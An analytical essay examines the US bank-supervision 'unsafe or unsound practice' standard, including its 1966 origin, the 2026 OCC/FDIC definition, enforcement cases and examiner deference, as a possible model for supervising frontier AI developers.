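# The "unsafe or unsound practice" standard in US bank supervision as a model for supervising AI developers

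## What the bank standard says and how supervisors use it

US federal officials may order a bank to stop an "unsafe or unsound practice" even when the bank has broken no specific rule. This power covers imprudent conduct generally, such as lending to weak borrowers without adequate collateral or holding too little capital against losses. Congress put the phrase into the main bank enforcement statute without defining it, and agencies and judges have disagreed about its meaning ever since. In 2026, two of the three federal bank agencies wrote their own definition.

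Some writers on AI policy now want officials to supervise frontier AI developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, roughly the way banks are supervised. Officials would need a legal basis for acting against carelessness that no rule anticipated, and the "unsafe or unsound practice" standard from bank supervision is an obvious place to look for one.

### The agencies and their examiners

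Three federal agencies supervise banks. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), a bureau of the Treasury, supervises national banks, federal savings associations and the federal branches of foreign banks. The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) supervises state-chartered banks that have not joined the Federal Reserve System. It also runs the Deposit Insurance Fund, which protects depositors when an insured bank fails. The Federal Reserve, the central bank, supervises the state-chartered banks that have joined and the holding companies that own banks. In the Federal Register (2026), the OCC and FDIC count 986 institutions under the OCC and 2,700 under the FDIC.

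Supervision here means continuing oversight by officials who may demand inside information and have discretion over what to do with it. Examiners do the daily work. They read a bank's internal records, question its staff and write a report of examination, and they can begin without suspecting wrongdoing. The FDIC assumes that small banks are examined every 12 or 18 months. According to Orrick's *Fed issues updated statement outlining supervisory principles* (2026), the Federal Reserve gives its examiners two objectives: to identify violations of law and significant threats to safety and soundness as early as possible, and to encourage or direct banks to take proportionate action.

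Supervisors can detect a problem early and still act late. Silicon Valley Bank failed in March 2023, and an independent review commissioned by Michelle Bowman, the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision, found that examiners had been slow to act. In October 2026 Bowman blamed a structure in which Washington sets examination policy, twelve regional Reserve Banks carry it out, and committees make it unclear who decides. She plans five regions, each under a named leader, according to The Standard's *Fed plans to overhaul bank supervision responsibilities, Bowman says*.

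### An undefined phrase and its 1966 gloss

Section 8 of the Federal Deposit Insurance Act (12 U.S.C. 1818) gives the agencies their main enforcement powers. Most of its provisions list several grounds for action. An agency may act against a violation of law or regulation, a breach of a condition it imposed in writing (when approving an application, for instance) or, mainly in cases against individuals, a breach of fiduciary duty. These grounds all depend on an existing obligation. The "unsafe or unsound practice" ground lets an agency act against imprudence that breaks no specific rule.

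The Financial Institutions Supervisory Act of 1966 gave the agencies the power to order a bank to stop unsafe or unsound practices. During the hearings, John Horne, chair of the Federal Home Loan Bank Board, which then regulated savings and loan associations, submitted a memorandum on what the phrase meant. An FDIC enforcement decision from the 1980s, 83-172b, recounts his argument. Horne called the phrase a generic term, like "negligence" or "probable cause", with a central meaning that officials must apply to constantly changing facts. No legislature lists every careless act that counts as negligence or every suspicious circumstance that gives police probable cause for an arrest or search, and Horne argued that nobody could list every imprudent banking practice either.

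Courts have treated Horne's description as the closest thing to a statutory definition because members read it into the record in both the House and the Senate. Other remarks from the same debate suggest a narrower power. Representative Wright Patman told the House that the new tools "relate strictly to the insurance risk", and lawyers still dispute whether a practice must threaten the bank's own financial soundness before an agency may act.

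For decades the agencies had no regulation defining an unsafe or unsound practice. In 1978 a federal appeals court, in a case that Groos National Bank brought against the OCC, held that Congress had meant to leave the "progressive definition" of these practices to the regulators' expertise. The OCC and FDIC relied on that passage when they proposed a definition on 30 October 2025. They received 36 comments and published the final rule on 1 September 2026.

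### The two definitions compared

Horne's wording and the wording of the 2026 rule have the same skeleton. Italics mark where they part.

| Element | Horne definition (1966) | 2026 rule |
|---|---|---|
| Conduct | "any action, or lack of action" | "a practice, act, or failure to act", alone or together with others |
| Imprudence | "contrary to generally accepted standards of prudent operation" | "contrary to generally accepted standards of prudent operation" |
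| Probability of harm, if the conduct continues | the *possible* consequences | *likely* |
| Gravity | *abnormal* risk or loss or damage | *material* harm, or a *material* risk of loss |
| Who or what suffers | the institution, its *shareholders*, or the agencies administering the insurance funds | the institution's *financial condition*, or the Deposit Insurance Fund |
| Harm already done | no separate test | sufficient if the conduct *materially harmed* the institution's financial condition |

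The wording of the imprudence element is identical. Two commenters asked the agencies to drop the element, but the agencies refused because banking requires taking risks, and without it a bank would face something close to strict liability for taking them.

The larger change is in the probability of harm. Under Horne's wording, an agency needs to show only a possible consequence, which can itself be just an abnormal risk. The 2026 rule requires a likely material harm, and the OCC's *Unsafe or Unsound Practices and Matters Requiring Attention* (2026), a bulletin to bank chief executives, contrasts "likely" with "merely possible". Risk alone is still enough only where the insurance fund is concerned. The agencies' example is a bank without proper arrangements for emergency funding. That failure may not affect the bank's present condition, but it raises the chance that the bank will collapse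 under stress and the fund will have to cover the losses.

The agencies also limit harm to "financial condition" to financial losses or other negative effects on capital, asset quality, earnings, liquidity or sensitivity to market risk. A weakness in a bank's computer systems can qualify if it is likely to lead to financial harm, for example through ransomware that shuts down the bank's services. Damage to reputation does not count unless it affects the bank's finances. Neither definition lists the bank's customers or the wider public among those harmed.

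The agencies also adjust the test to the bank. When a bank's size, complexity and activities pose more risk, they treat a smaller amount of harm as material and expect more prudence. They look at each business line of a large bank, but for a community bank they may look only at the loan portfolio as a whole.

The OCC and FDIC say their purpose is to have examiners put material financial risks ahead of concerns about policies, process and documentation. This directly affects anyone who hopes to use the standard against weak safety culture (the shared habits and incentives that determine how an organisation treats risk in practice).

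### From an examiner's remark to the end of deposit insurance

An agency has a graded series of responses, and most problems never leave its lower end.

The lowest level of criticism is the supervisory observation, an informal note of a weakness in a bank's policies, practices, condition or operations. The bank need not correct the weakness, write a plan or tell its board. Examiners may repeat the observation at each examination, but they may not escalate it merely because the bank has ignored it. They can, however, use the underlying facts when they set the bank's ratings, which are confidential scores for capital, asset quality, management, earnings, liquidity and sensitivity to market risk. The law firm Crowell & Moring, in *OCC and FDIC Redefine "Unsafe or Unsound Practices"* (2026), advises banks to keep tracking observations for this reason, because a banking group with a poor management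 rating can lose its "well managed" status and the activities that depend on it.

The next tool is the matter requiring attention (MRA), a written finding, normally confidential, in which an examiner tells the bank's board that the bank must correct a problem. Under the 2026 rule, examiners may issue an MRA for imprudent conduct if material harm "could reasonably be expected" under current or reasonably foreseeable conditions. The agencies set this threshold lower than "likely" so that examiners can step in before a practice becomes unsafe or unsound. Using Silicon Valley Bank as an example, they argue that throughout 2022 examiners could have called a considerable rise in interest rates reasonably foreseeable, and that a bank's vulnerability to that rise could have justified an MRA, whether or not a rise was the most likely outcome. The example suits the agencies, who were answering critics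 of the narrower standard, but it does show how broadly they interpret the rule's wording.

Examiners may also issue an MRA for an actual violation of a banking law without showing material harm. The agencies intend to do this only for substantive violations, meaning those that form a pattern, have more than a minimal effect on the bank or its customers, call for more than minimal restitution, or involve insider misconduct.

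The agencies base MRAs on their powers to inspect banks, not on section 8. They point to a 1951 examiners' manual that told examiners to write up matters requiring attention, fifteen years before Congress gave the agencies general enforcement powers. A bank's failure to fix an MRA is therefore not, by itself, an unsafe or unsound practice. To go further, the agency has to prove that the underlying conduct meets the full definition. The OCC expects to issue fewer MRAs under the new test and estimates that banks will probably save more than $100 million a year, though it concedes that a precise figure is hard to reach.

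Under Section 8, an agency may seek a cease-and-desist order, a binding order to stop a practice and, where needed, repair its effects. It may do so if, in its opinion, a bank is engaging or has engaged in an unsafe or unsound practice, or if it has reasonable cause to believe that the bank is about to. The agency serves a notice of charges, which the bank can contest at a hearing before an administrative law judge. The judge recommends a decision to the agency's leadership, which then decides the case.

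Case 83-172b followed this course. In July 1983 the FDIC charged a state bank, whose name it withheld from the published decision, with hazardous lending and lax collection. The bank's doubtful assets equalled 205.6 per cent of its equity capital and reserves. About 11.7 per cent of its loans were overdue, and a figure much above 5 per cent causes concern. The directors had neglected the problems after a warning in the August 1980 examination report. The administrative law judge recommended dismissing the case because the bank was improving. The FDIC's board disagreed and held that a bank can still receive an order after it stops its bad practices. Otherwise, it reasoned, banks could misbehave with virtual impunity and stop whenever a regulator challenged them. A federal appeals court affirmed the decision in 1985.

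Because hearings take time, section 8 also lets the agency issue a temporary order while the case is pending. To do so, the agency must determine that, before the proceedings end, the practice is likely to cause insolvency or a significant dissipation of assets or earnings, weaken the bank's condition, or otherwise prejudice depositors' interests.

Civil penalties come in three tiers. Tier 1 covers breaches of law, orders and written conditions, and an unsafe or unsound practice alone cannot trigger it. For Tier 2, the agency must show that the bank or individual recklessly engaged in the practice, and that the practice either was part of a pattern of misconduct, caused or was likely to cause more than a minimal loss to the bank, or brought the offender a gain. The statutory maximum is $25,000 for each day the practice continues, before adjustment for inflation. Tier 3 has a higher maximum,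 and the agency must show that the bank or individual knowingly engaged in the practice and knowingly or recklessly caused a substantial loss to the bank or a substantial gain for the offender.

An agency may remove an individual from banking and prohibit a return if it proves misconduct, a harmful effect and culpability. An unsafe or unsound practice can count as the misconduct. To prove the effect, the agency can show that the bank has suffered or "will probably suffer" financial loss or other damage, or that the practice could prejudice depositors. Culpability means personal dishonesty, or a wilful or continuing disregard for the bank's safety. Only the FDIC may terminate a bank's deposit insurance, and few banks could keep their depositors without it. An unsafe or unsound practice by the bank or its directors is a sufficient ground for termination.

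The same phrase thus supports very different sanctions, and Congress controlled their severity mostly by adding conditions to each remedy. The heavier penalties and removal require proof of recklessness or intent, but a cease-and-desist order does not. Someone drafting a similar duty for another industry could keep the standard broad and put the demanding tests in the remedies, as Congress did, or narrow the standard itself, as the OCC and FDIC have now done.

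### Whom the 2026 rule covers

The rule takes effect on 2 November 2026 and applies only prospectively. It binds the OCC and FDIC when they supervise or bring enforcement actions against their own institutions. The OCC already began using revised examination manuals on 27 August, and the FDIC has replaced its older categories of findings with a single category, matters requiring attention (MRAs), for examination reports issued after 31 August.

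The final rule does not cover individuals, although the agencies had proposed to include directors, officers and other "institution-affiliated parties". A loan officer at a very large bank might lend recklessly and cause a sizeable loss without materially harming the bank as a whole. Under the proposed rule, the officer could have escaped any sanction, moved to a smaller bank and done the same again. The agencies will therefore continue to judge individuals by their earlier standards and the appellate case law, which for most purposes means Horne's wording. The law firm Crowell & Moring tells its clients that directors' and officers' personal exposure has not narrowed.

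The Federal Reserve did not join the rule. Its supervision staff changed their practice through guidance, which needs no public comment and which later leadership can withdraw just as easily. In April 2026, Guynn and Williams's *Updated Statement of Supervisory Operating Principles* (2026) replaced a statement from the previous October. The accountancy firm PwC (2026) summarises its enforcement test as an "abnormal probability of abnormal harm" to the firm's financial condition, or abnormal harm that has already happened, where "abnormal" means substantially higher than normal, or significant. The test keeps Horne's adjective but also applies it to probability, which Horne did not do. The staff's threshold for an MRA was a "significant probability of significant harm". These thresholds may have changed since, because the Federal Reserve's *Updated Statement of Supervisory Operating Principles*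 (2026) is now dated 24 September.

A state-chartered bank may therefore face a different test depending on whether it has joined the Federal Reserve System. State supervisors also have their own standards. Their national association warned the OCC and FDIC of inconsistent outcomes and asked them to wait for the Federal Reserve, but the two agencies did not wait.

No lawsuit against the rule seems to have been reported by early October 2026. A group called the Citizens Rulemaking Alliance petitioned the FDIC over the proposal, arguing that the MRA framework imposed paperwork requirements without the clearance needed under federal law. The agencies rejected that argument in the final rule, saying that their authority to issue MRAs comes from their inspection powers and that each MRA is specific to one bank. Banks have little reason to sue over a definition that narrows what officials can charge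 them with. A court is more likely to review the rule when an agency first relies on it in a contested case.

### The proposal to supervise AI developers

The argument for extending this kind of oversight to AI comes chiefly from Peter Wills's *The Case for Supervising Frontier AI Developers* (2025), written for GovAI, an AI governance research organisation. Wills defines supervision by two elements that he traces to bank oversight. First, supervisors can gather information outside any formal investigation by reading internal documents, sitting in on meetings and interviewing employees at every level. Second, they can choose how to respond, whether with informal advice, a required change, a delayed product or formal enforcement.

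Wills would start with a statute that prohibits AI developers from certain activities, such as training a model with more than a set amount of computing power, unless they submit to supervision. This resembles a bank charter, which also makes supervision a condition of doing the activity. Developers would report regularly on their activities, safety measures and test results, and supervisors could ask for more information when something worried them.

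At first, supervisors would mostly learn and would share good safety practices among developers. If they later identified serious risks, they could delay a deployment, require changes to a system or, in extreme cases, revoke a licence. Wills also wants them to see what the public cannot, including a developer's unannounced capabilities and internal use of AI tools, which a regime that starts only at public release would miss.

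In the full paper, *Regulatory Supervision of Frontier AI Developers*, he would allow supervision only where no other form of regulation can meet the objective, where the objective matters more than the danger of giving officials so much discretion, and where supervision could succeed. He thinks developers such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta meet those conditions, though he grants that supervisors may act arbitrarily or grow too deferential to the firms they watch. A later essay, *Dedicated continuous supervision of AI companies*, builds on his work and concludes that finance is a more illuminating model than nuclear power, even though nuclear accidents look more like the catastrophes people fear from AI.

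In the post, Wills is specific about what supervisors could see and do, but less specific about what a developer must have done wrong before they can act. He ties consequences to a breach of "legal requirements" in one place and to the discovery of serious risks in another, and he does not draft the requirement. Bank examiners have comparable access and a similar range of informal responses, but once a bank refuses to cooperate, the agency has to prove one of the grounds in section 8. If the bank has broken no rule, the agency usually has to prove an unsafe or unsound practice, starting with the claim that the bank's conduct was imprudent.

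## Showing that conduct was imprudent: where accepted standards come from

To prove imprudence, an agency has to point to a standard of prudent operation and show that the bank departed from it. Neither Horne's definition nor the 2026 rule lists the "generally accepted standards" it refers to.

In ordinary lending this causes little trouble, because bankers broadly agree that a lender should check a borrower's finances, take adequate collateral and pursue late payments. An examiner who finds a bank neglecting all three can call it careless without citing a rule. The FDIC's *In the Matter of The Citizens Bank of Clovis* (1993) is an example. The bank, in New Mexico, spent much of its defence proving that it had broken no specific law or regulation, and it argued that its loan manual met every requirement of the manual FDIC examiners use. The FDIC's board replied that the bank had missed the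 point. An examiner had testified that the examination manual was a guide and "not a bible". The administrative law judge found unsafe or unsound practices in the number of doubtful loans, weak checks on borrowers and incomplete policies. The board agreed, and a federal appeals court later affirmed its decision.

So a bank cannot defend itself merely by showing that it followed published guidance. But it can still argue that it was doing something new for which no guidance existed, and so had no accepted standard to depart from.

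### Unsigned checks at T Bank

Curry (2014), the Comptroller of the Currency and head of the OCC, considered that argument in *In the Matter of Patrick Adams*, a case about a small Texas bank. He rejected most of it but kept a condition that matters for anyone drafting a similar duty.

Patrick Adams was the first president and chief executive of T Bank, which opened in Dallas in November 2004. From December 2005 to August 2007 the bank handled payments for about 60 merchants that sold things such as diet supplements, discount travel clubs, credit repair and a petrol additive, mostly over the internet and by mail order. The merchants took payment by remotely created check. The customer gives an account number and agrees by phone or online to pay, and the merchant's payment company creates a check on that account without the customer's signature. If the customer never agreed, or has too little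 money in the account, the customer's bank sends the check back. The bank that first accepted an unauthorised check has to reimburse the customer.

T Bank made its money from returned checks. The merchants paid it three to five dollars for each one, and the business brought in about $1.9 million, enough to make the new bank profitable. One merchant forecast that 2 per cent of its checks would be returned, but 73 per cent were. Another reported a past return rate of 2 to 3 per cent when it opened its account, but its rate later reached 87 per cent. For most of the period the bank counted returns only as income, and it had no policy on how many it would tolerate before closing an account.

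In 2011 the OCC's enforcement lawyers charged Adams with unsafe or unsound practices. They alleged that he had failed to make sure the bank vetted the merchants, controlled the risks and tracked complaints, and that he had let the deposits continue although customers might be suffering harm. They asked for a cease-and-desist order and a $100,000 penalty. The administrative law judge, who had heard the witnesses, recommended dismissal. One of his reasons was that the OCC had not defined prudent conduct for this business before Adams entered it, so the examiners were judging him in retrospect. The chronology partly supported him. The OCC's first bulletin to mention remotely created checks came out in April 2008, after T Bank had left the business, and the OCC's own expert on payment systems testified that he had not known of their use in the retail market until 2007.

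Curry held that the judge was wrong to require guidance on the specific product, because supervisors would then have to wait until they had enough experience of a new practice to write about it. He held that they can instead identify more general risks that make the practice a departure from accepted standards. But he rejected his own lawyers' claim that examiners need only establish which acts were imprudent, without establishing what adequate conduct would have been. Curry answered that Horne's wording requires "some showing" of the relevant standards and of the departure from them.

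Most of that showing came from guidance on similar activities. In a 2001 handbook on processing card payments, the OCC had told banks to vet merchants, watch each merchant's returns daily and hold reserves against them. In its guidance on electronic transfers, it had identified credit-repair services and some mail-order companies as riskier customers and warned that many unauthorised returns often indicate fraud. A 2004 bulletin was the most useful for a case about novelty because it covered new products in general, so it applied to remotely created checks whether or not the OCC had foreseen them. In it, the OCC told banks to investigate the risks before introducing any new product and to set up controls and monitoring, and called a failure to do so an unsafe or unsound practice.

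Curry also read two of the bank's own documents as reflecting what Adams himself understood prudent banking to require. One was a checklist Adams drew up in April 2006 of documents to collect from each merchant. The other was an August 2006 contract that obliged the payment company to carry out "industry standard due diligence". The bank's compliance officer emailed Adams about missing documents in May 2006, and she could not recall one merchant whose file was complete. That August he told her to let a new merchant start before it had agreed in writing to set money aside as a reserve, because the bank needed the deposits. A law firm warned the bank that some merchants might not be genuine businesses, and Adams let several of them process checks anyway. After their 2006 examination, the OCC's examiners named the payment company in two matters requiring attention, so by then the bank had a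 specific warning as well as general guidance.

Curry's ruling is limited authority. He held that the judge had applied the wrong legal tests (including the financial-integrity limit), but he dismissed the charges without making any findings because a new round of fact-finding would have taken too long. He concluded only that the evidence "could support" a finding of unsafe or unsound practices. No court reviewed the ruling, and he headed the agency that had brought the case. T Bank was also an easy case because the practice, though new, closely resembled existing ones: a check without a signature is much like a card payment or an electronic transfer. An agency would have a harder time borrowing standards for an activity that doesn't closely resemble an existing one.

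A bank can also be imprudent by taking an accepted practice too far. *Frontier State Bank v. Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation* (O'Brien, 2012) concerned an Oklahoma bank that borrowed short-term, bought long-term investments and kept the difference in interest. The FDIC had said in its handbook that such programmes were an efficient use of spare capital when well designed, but brought imprudent levels of interest-rate risk when badly managed. According to the FDIC, other banks usually did this as a single transaction, while Frontier did it continuously with more than half of its assets. The FDIC ordered the bank to cut the risk, and the appeals court let the order stand.

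### The weight of an examiner's opinion

The standards are mostly unwritten, so much depends on who states them. At a hearing, that person is usually an examiner, and a judge may not treat the examiner as just another expert witness.

The rule comes from the 11th Circuit's *Sunshine State Bank v. Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation* (1986). Examiners had looked at a Miami bank's loans in 1983 and marked about 47 per cent of them as doubtful to some degree. The administrative law judge reviewed the 106 ratings the bank contested himself and changed 75 of them, which cut total bad assets from over $32 million to $18.6 million. The FDIC's board decided that he had wrongly substituted his judgement for the examiners' and raised the figure to $26.5 million. It also banned the family that ran the bank from the industry.

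The court sided with the board and adopted its reasoning word for word. An examiner's rating combines verifiable facts, such as how many months a payment is overdue or what property secures the loan, with a conclusion about how likely the borrower is to repay. The judge may decide the facts afresh but must accept the conclusion unless it lacks a factual basis, is arbitrary, or falls outside a "zone of reasonableness". The board conceded that examiners are "by no means infallible", but argued that a prediction can never be strictly proved and that Congress had given the job of predicting to people with long training for it.

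The court gave considerable weight to these examiners' experience. They had spent over 3,000 hours on the bank's assets. Their leader had taken part in more than 500 examinations, and the other five in more than 1,650 between them.

Rating a loan is quite different from judging whether a bank acted prudently, but the agencies came to apply the same rule to both. In the Adams case, Curry treated the meaning of the statutory phrase as a question of law, on which examiners deserve no deference. He said the judge does owe deference, of the kind the court described in the Miami case, to examiners' judgement of whether a set of facts amounts to an unsafe or unsound practice.

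This gives examiners a great deal of power in a dispute over a new practice. They find the facts and testify to the standard, and the judge has to accept their view of whether the facts fall short of it, if that view is reasonable. The requirement of "some showing" keeps the standard from being simply the examiner's opinion. In T Bank's case the showing was substantial, because the payments expert tied each of his criticisms to guidance that the OCC had already published.

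The case for deference would be harder to make for an AI supervisor, at least in the early years. An official who examined six frontier developers once a year would need more than eighty years to take part in 500 examinations. Supervisors who worked inside a developer could soon spend 3,000 hours there, but they would learn how only one company works, and a claim about "generally accepted" standards requires comparison. Supervisors could still bring relevant experience from elsewhere. The OCC's payments expert had only recently heard of retailers using remotely created checks, but Curry relied on him because he knew related products well. A computer security specialist could likewise draw on related experience to testify about how an AI developer protects its models from theft. Few people could testify in this way about whether a developer had tested adequately for deception by a model, because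 nobody has a long record of such testing.

### What the 2026 rule leaves to judgement

Banks hoped that the OCC and FDIC would use their new rule to specify the accepted standards. Commenters asked the agencies to publish a list of the standards and any updates to it, to give guidance on emerging risks and novel activities, and to create a safe harbour, meaning conditions under which they would presume a bank prudent. One commenter asked for a promise that examiners would not base findings of imprudence on "best practices", which examiners often identify by comparing how similar banks handle the same problem.

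In the Federal Register the agencies refused to list accepted standards or set a bright-line rule. They regard accepted standards as a matter of examiner judgement, "based on objective facts and sound reasoning". They also adopted no safe harbour, and gave no separate reason for that when they explained the imprudence element. As the banks wanted, they agreed that a bank can fall short of best practices and still meet accepted standards. But they kept the right to decide that a widespread practice is generally imprudent.

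Flagstar (2025), a regional bank with about $92 billion in assets, objected in a letter on the proposed rule that the agencies had made "two circular statements". The agencies had said that a practice must be contrary to accepted standards to count as unsafe or unsound, and that only a practice that deviates from accepted standards can count. Neither statement specifies those standards. Flagstar pointed out that accountants can look up generally accepted accounting principles, but banks cannot look up generally accepted standards of prudent operation.

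Flagstar also warned of "regulatory drift", in which examiners see a practice at one bank, approve of it, press other banks to adopt it, and in time treat it as a requirement, all in confidential correspondence. For example, it said that Federal Reserve guidance on financial models began as a way to check models that carried material risk, but examiners ended up applying it to basic spreadsheets. If the agencies would not publish the standards, Flagstar wanted them to drop the element and ask only whether a practice had caused, or was demonstrably likely to cause, material financial harm.

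The agencies kept the element to avoid strict liability for risk-taking, and their concession on best practices partly addressed the worry about drift. They never really answered the charge of circularity. They said examiners should reason from objective facts but left open what examiners should conclude. If Horne was right to compare the phrase to negligence, that may be the most anyone can offer.

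If a widespread practice can be imprudent, "generally accepted" cannot simply mean accepted by most banks. It has to mean something closer to what informed people would accept on reflection, and the agency's examiners make that judgment. Before 2008, many banks built rising house prices into their models, and the industry thought this prudent. Flagstar took this as proof that accepted standards mislead and that examiners should look at likely harm instead. But an examiner in 2006 who shared the industry's belief about house prices would also have thought serious harm unlikely, so looking only at harm would not have prevented the mistake. An examiner with the authority and nerve to call the common view imprudent would have helped.

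### Four baselines for AI developers

Bank examiners can draw on handbooks and thousands of comparable firms, whereas frontier AI developers are few and most of their work is new. Several of these developers publish safety frameworks, which set out the dangerous capabilities they will test their models for and the safeguards they will apply if they find them. A supervisor trying to prove imprudence could look for a standard in four obvious places: the company's own framework, the common practice of developers, technical standards, and codes written under statute.

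The bank cases suggest three tests for each source of standards. The company should have been able to know the standard when it acted, which was the judge's concern in the Adams case. The company should not be able to lower the standard by itself, or the standard will not restrain it. The standard should also cover practices that nobody foresaw, since that is the reason for having an open-ended duty.

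| Baseline | Could the company know it in advance? | Can the company lower it alone? | Does it cover a new practice? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Its own published framework | Yes | Yes, by revising it | Only if the company drafted it broadly |
| Practice common among developers | In part, since much of it is confidential | No, but a few firms can lower it together | Seldom, until a common practice forms |
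| Technical standards | Yes, once published | No, though its staff may help to write them | Standards for process do; specific ones do not |
| Codes written under statute | Yes | No, unless it is free not to sign | Through general clauses, or after revision |

To compare them, suppose a developer lets an unreleased model rewrite part of the software that trains its successor, and no person reviews the changes.

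The company's own framework is the easiest standard to prove, because the company wrote it and can hardly claim not to have known about it. But the framework may cover only models that the company is about to release, which leaves out unreviewed internal work. The company can also weaken it. In the April 2025 version of its Preparedness Framework, OpenAI reserved the right to adjust its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. Something similar happened on a small scale at T Bank, whose May 2006 checklist called for the merchants' financial information. The July version listed their current financial statements only as "preferred", and a consultant later criticised the bank for it.

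Holding companies strictly to their own promises would also reward those that promise little. Curry's use of the checklist is a better model. He treated it as evidence that Adams knew what prudence required, and took the legal standard itself from elsewhere. An AI supervisor could use a developer's framework in the same way, and a developer that deleted a safeguard from it shortly before an accident would then have to explain why. The supervisor would have to judge the company by the version in force when it acted. In the Clovis case, the FDIC refused to consider a policy statement that took effect almost two years after the examination. The same principle would stop a developer from rewriting its framework afterwards and relying on the new version in its defense.

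Common practice is the weakest of the four sources among AI developers, though it is the most natural reading of "generally accepted." With half a dozen firms, a change at two of them can shift the norm, and each has a commercial reason to drop an expensive precaution when a rival does. Outsiders know little about what the firms do internally, and the firms know little about each other. In the invented case, there may be no common practice, because only one or two developers have a model good enough to do the work.

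In tort law, a company can be liable even if it followed its industry's common practice. In March 1928, two tugs lost barges of coal in a gale off New Jersey. They had no working radio sets, so their masters missed forecasts that led other tugs to take shelter. The tugs' owner argued that tug companies did not generally supply radios, but in *The T.J. Hooper* (1932) a federal appeals court held it liable. Judge Learned Hand accepted that common practice is usually a fair measure of prudence, but wrote that "a whole calling may have unduly lagged" in taking up new devices. The court could judge prudence without relying on custom because the danger was familiar and a suitable radio was cheap and easy to get.

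The agencies' right to call a widespread bank practice imprudent rests on the same idea, and an AI supervisor would need it more than they do. The facts of the case also show the idea's limits. Having a second person review important software changes is an old and fairly cheap precaution, so a supervisor could fault the developer in the invented case even if every rival had stopped doing it. Some AI safeguards, such as methods for reading a model's intentions from its internal activity, are still research projects, and a developer that goes without one is not like a tug owner who would not buy a radio. One careful company's use of an expensive precaution also doesn't oblige the others to adopt it, for the reason the OCC and FDIC gave on best practices. The hard cases will involve safeguards that work fairly well and cost a good deal.

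Technical standards have the advantage of coming from outside any one company. The existing ones mostly concern process. ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard, covers how an organisation should manage its AI systems, and the US standards agency NIST publishes a voluntary framework for managing AI risk. These are general enough to apply to the unreviewed training software, so a supervisor could ask whether the developer had assessed the risk before it started. But a company can satisfy them with paperwork. A standard that required particular tests would be harder to satisfy that way, but it would probably be out of date by the time a committee had agreed on it. Flagstar's complaint about drift also applies, because standards written for the most capable models could end up governing small companies and harmless tools.

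Codes written under statute, such as the EU's 2025 code of practice for general-purpose AI, which developers may choose to sign, have the firmest legal basis. The main question is how far following a code should protect a company from a finding of imprudence. If the protection is complete, a new practice that the drafters missed is lawful until someone revises the code. If there is no protection, companies have less reason to sign and can fairly ask what else they should have done. In the Clovis case, the FDIC took the strict view that following the examiners' manual was no defence. A milder rule would presume a company prudent on the matters the code covers and leave the supervisor free to act on the rest.

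Congress has let the agencies avoid the search for accepted standards when they regulate bank capital. Under a 1983 statute, a bank agency may set a minimum level of capital for a particular bank and may treat a failure to hold it as an unsafe and unsound practice. In the Frontier case, O'Brien held that courts cannot review the level the agency chooses, because Congress left it to the agency's discretion and gave judges nothing to measure it against. He noted that examiners found it hard to relate capital to risk precisely. A legislature could give an AI supervisor the same power over, for example, the security measures that a particular developer must maintain. The developer would know its obligation exactly and could not lower it, but it would have very little protection if the supervisor set the requirement badly.

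None of the four baselines passes all three tests, but T Bank's case suggests a way to fill the gap. The OCC's 2004 bulletin applied to new products of any kind, banks could read it before they launched one, and no bank could amend it. An AI supervisor could publish an equivalent before bringing any case, requiring developers to identify the risks of a new kind of training, internal use or release, set limits, and monitor the results. The developer in the invented case would then have had notice, even without a rule about models that rewrite training software. Without such a document, the supervisor's first case about a new practice would rest on analogies and the opinions of examiners with little experience.

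## Whose harm counts: the dispute over the bank's financial soundness

After proving imprudence, an agency must connect the conduct to some harm. Horne's definition left out harm to customers and the wider public. This mattered when an agency tried to use the standard on behalf of borrowers in a case about a clerical mix-up over mortgage interest.

### Gulf Federal and the 365-day year

The Fifth Circuit's *Gulf Federal Savings and Loan Association v. Federal Home Loan Bank Board* (1981) concerned a lender near New Orleans that took deposits and made home loans. From 1965 Gulf Federal calculated interest by a method common in the area, dividing the yearly rate by 360 and charging the resulting daily rate for all 365 days. A stated rate of 8 per cent became about 8.11 per cent, which adds roughly $11 a year for every $10,000 owed. Everyone in the case agreed that lenders could lawfully use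 this method.

In June 1969 the directors voted to switch to a 365-day year, and loan officers added a sentence to the contract forms saying so. Nobody changed the actual calculation. The directors reversed their vote in October, but the officers kept using the altered forms until February 1973. More than 400 borrowers signed them, and one noticed that the contract promised the 365-day method in the middle of a dense text but stated an exact monthly payment calculated by the old method.

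The Board, the agency Horne had once chaired, charged Gulf Federal with an unsafe or unsound practice for signing contracts and then breaching them. It ordered the association to recalculate the interest and repay the difference. The overcharges came to about $80,000, or less than $200 a borrower, and Gulf Federal had about $75 million in assets. To satisfy the harm element, the Board identified the risks that borrowers might claim their money back and that the public might lose confidence in the association.

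The court rejected both. It considered the first risk small and remote, and said the Board's order would turn it into a certain loss by making Gulf Federal pay at once, whether or not it owed the money. On the second, the court distinguished doubts about whether a lender's contracts were fair from the panics of the 1930s, when people doubted that banks could pay them. It reasoned that if doubts about fairness were enough, the Board could police anything the public might dislike, leading to "open-ended supervision". The court relied on Patman's remark about the insurance risk and on the examples Horne had given Congress, which included excessive dividends, careless control of expenses and inadequate liquidity. It concluded that "unsafe or unsound" covers only practices that threaten an association's "financial integrity". The court refused a rehearing in November (Leagle, 1981).

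The facts made it easy for the court to adopt a narrow rule. Nobody alleged bad faith. The judges decided that under Louisiana law the typed monthly payment expressed the real agreement, so Gulf Federal had not breached its contracts, and some borrowers filed a brief supporting it. A court facing deliberate overcharging might have been less worried about giving the Board too much power.

The court also left unclear how strict its limit was. It first asked for a "reasonably direct effect" on financial soundness, then confined the phrase "unsafe or unsound practice" to an association's financial condition, and finally required a threat to its financial integrity. A $2 million loss would have affected Gulf Federal's financial condition without necessarily endangering its survival. Later courts and agencies could choose whichever wording suited them.

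### How the limit spread, and where it stopped

Most US federal appeals courts cover regions called circuits, and one circuit's reading of a law does not bind another. Curry surveyed nine circuits in the OCC's *Final Decision Terminating Enforcement Action* (2014) in the Adams case. He was defending his own agency's reading, so his classification of the circuits needs some checking.

The Fifth Circuit repeated the limit in *First National Bank of Bellaire* (1983), rejected the OCC's argument that it bound only the Home Loan Bank Board, and extended it to violations of law. But the court applied it less strictly, asking only whether the law on loans to insiders was of a kind directly related to a bank's soundness, not whether these loans had endangered this bank. Curry thought this form of the limit hardly differed from Horne's definition. He also pointed out that the Fifth Circuit had endorsed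 a version of that definition in *First National Bank of Lamarque v. Smith* (1980), the year before it decided Gulf Federal.

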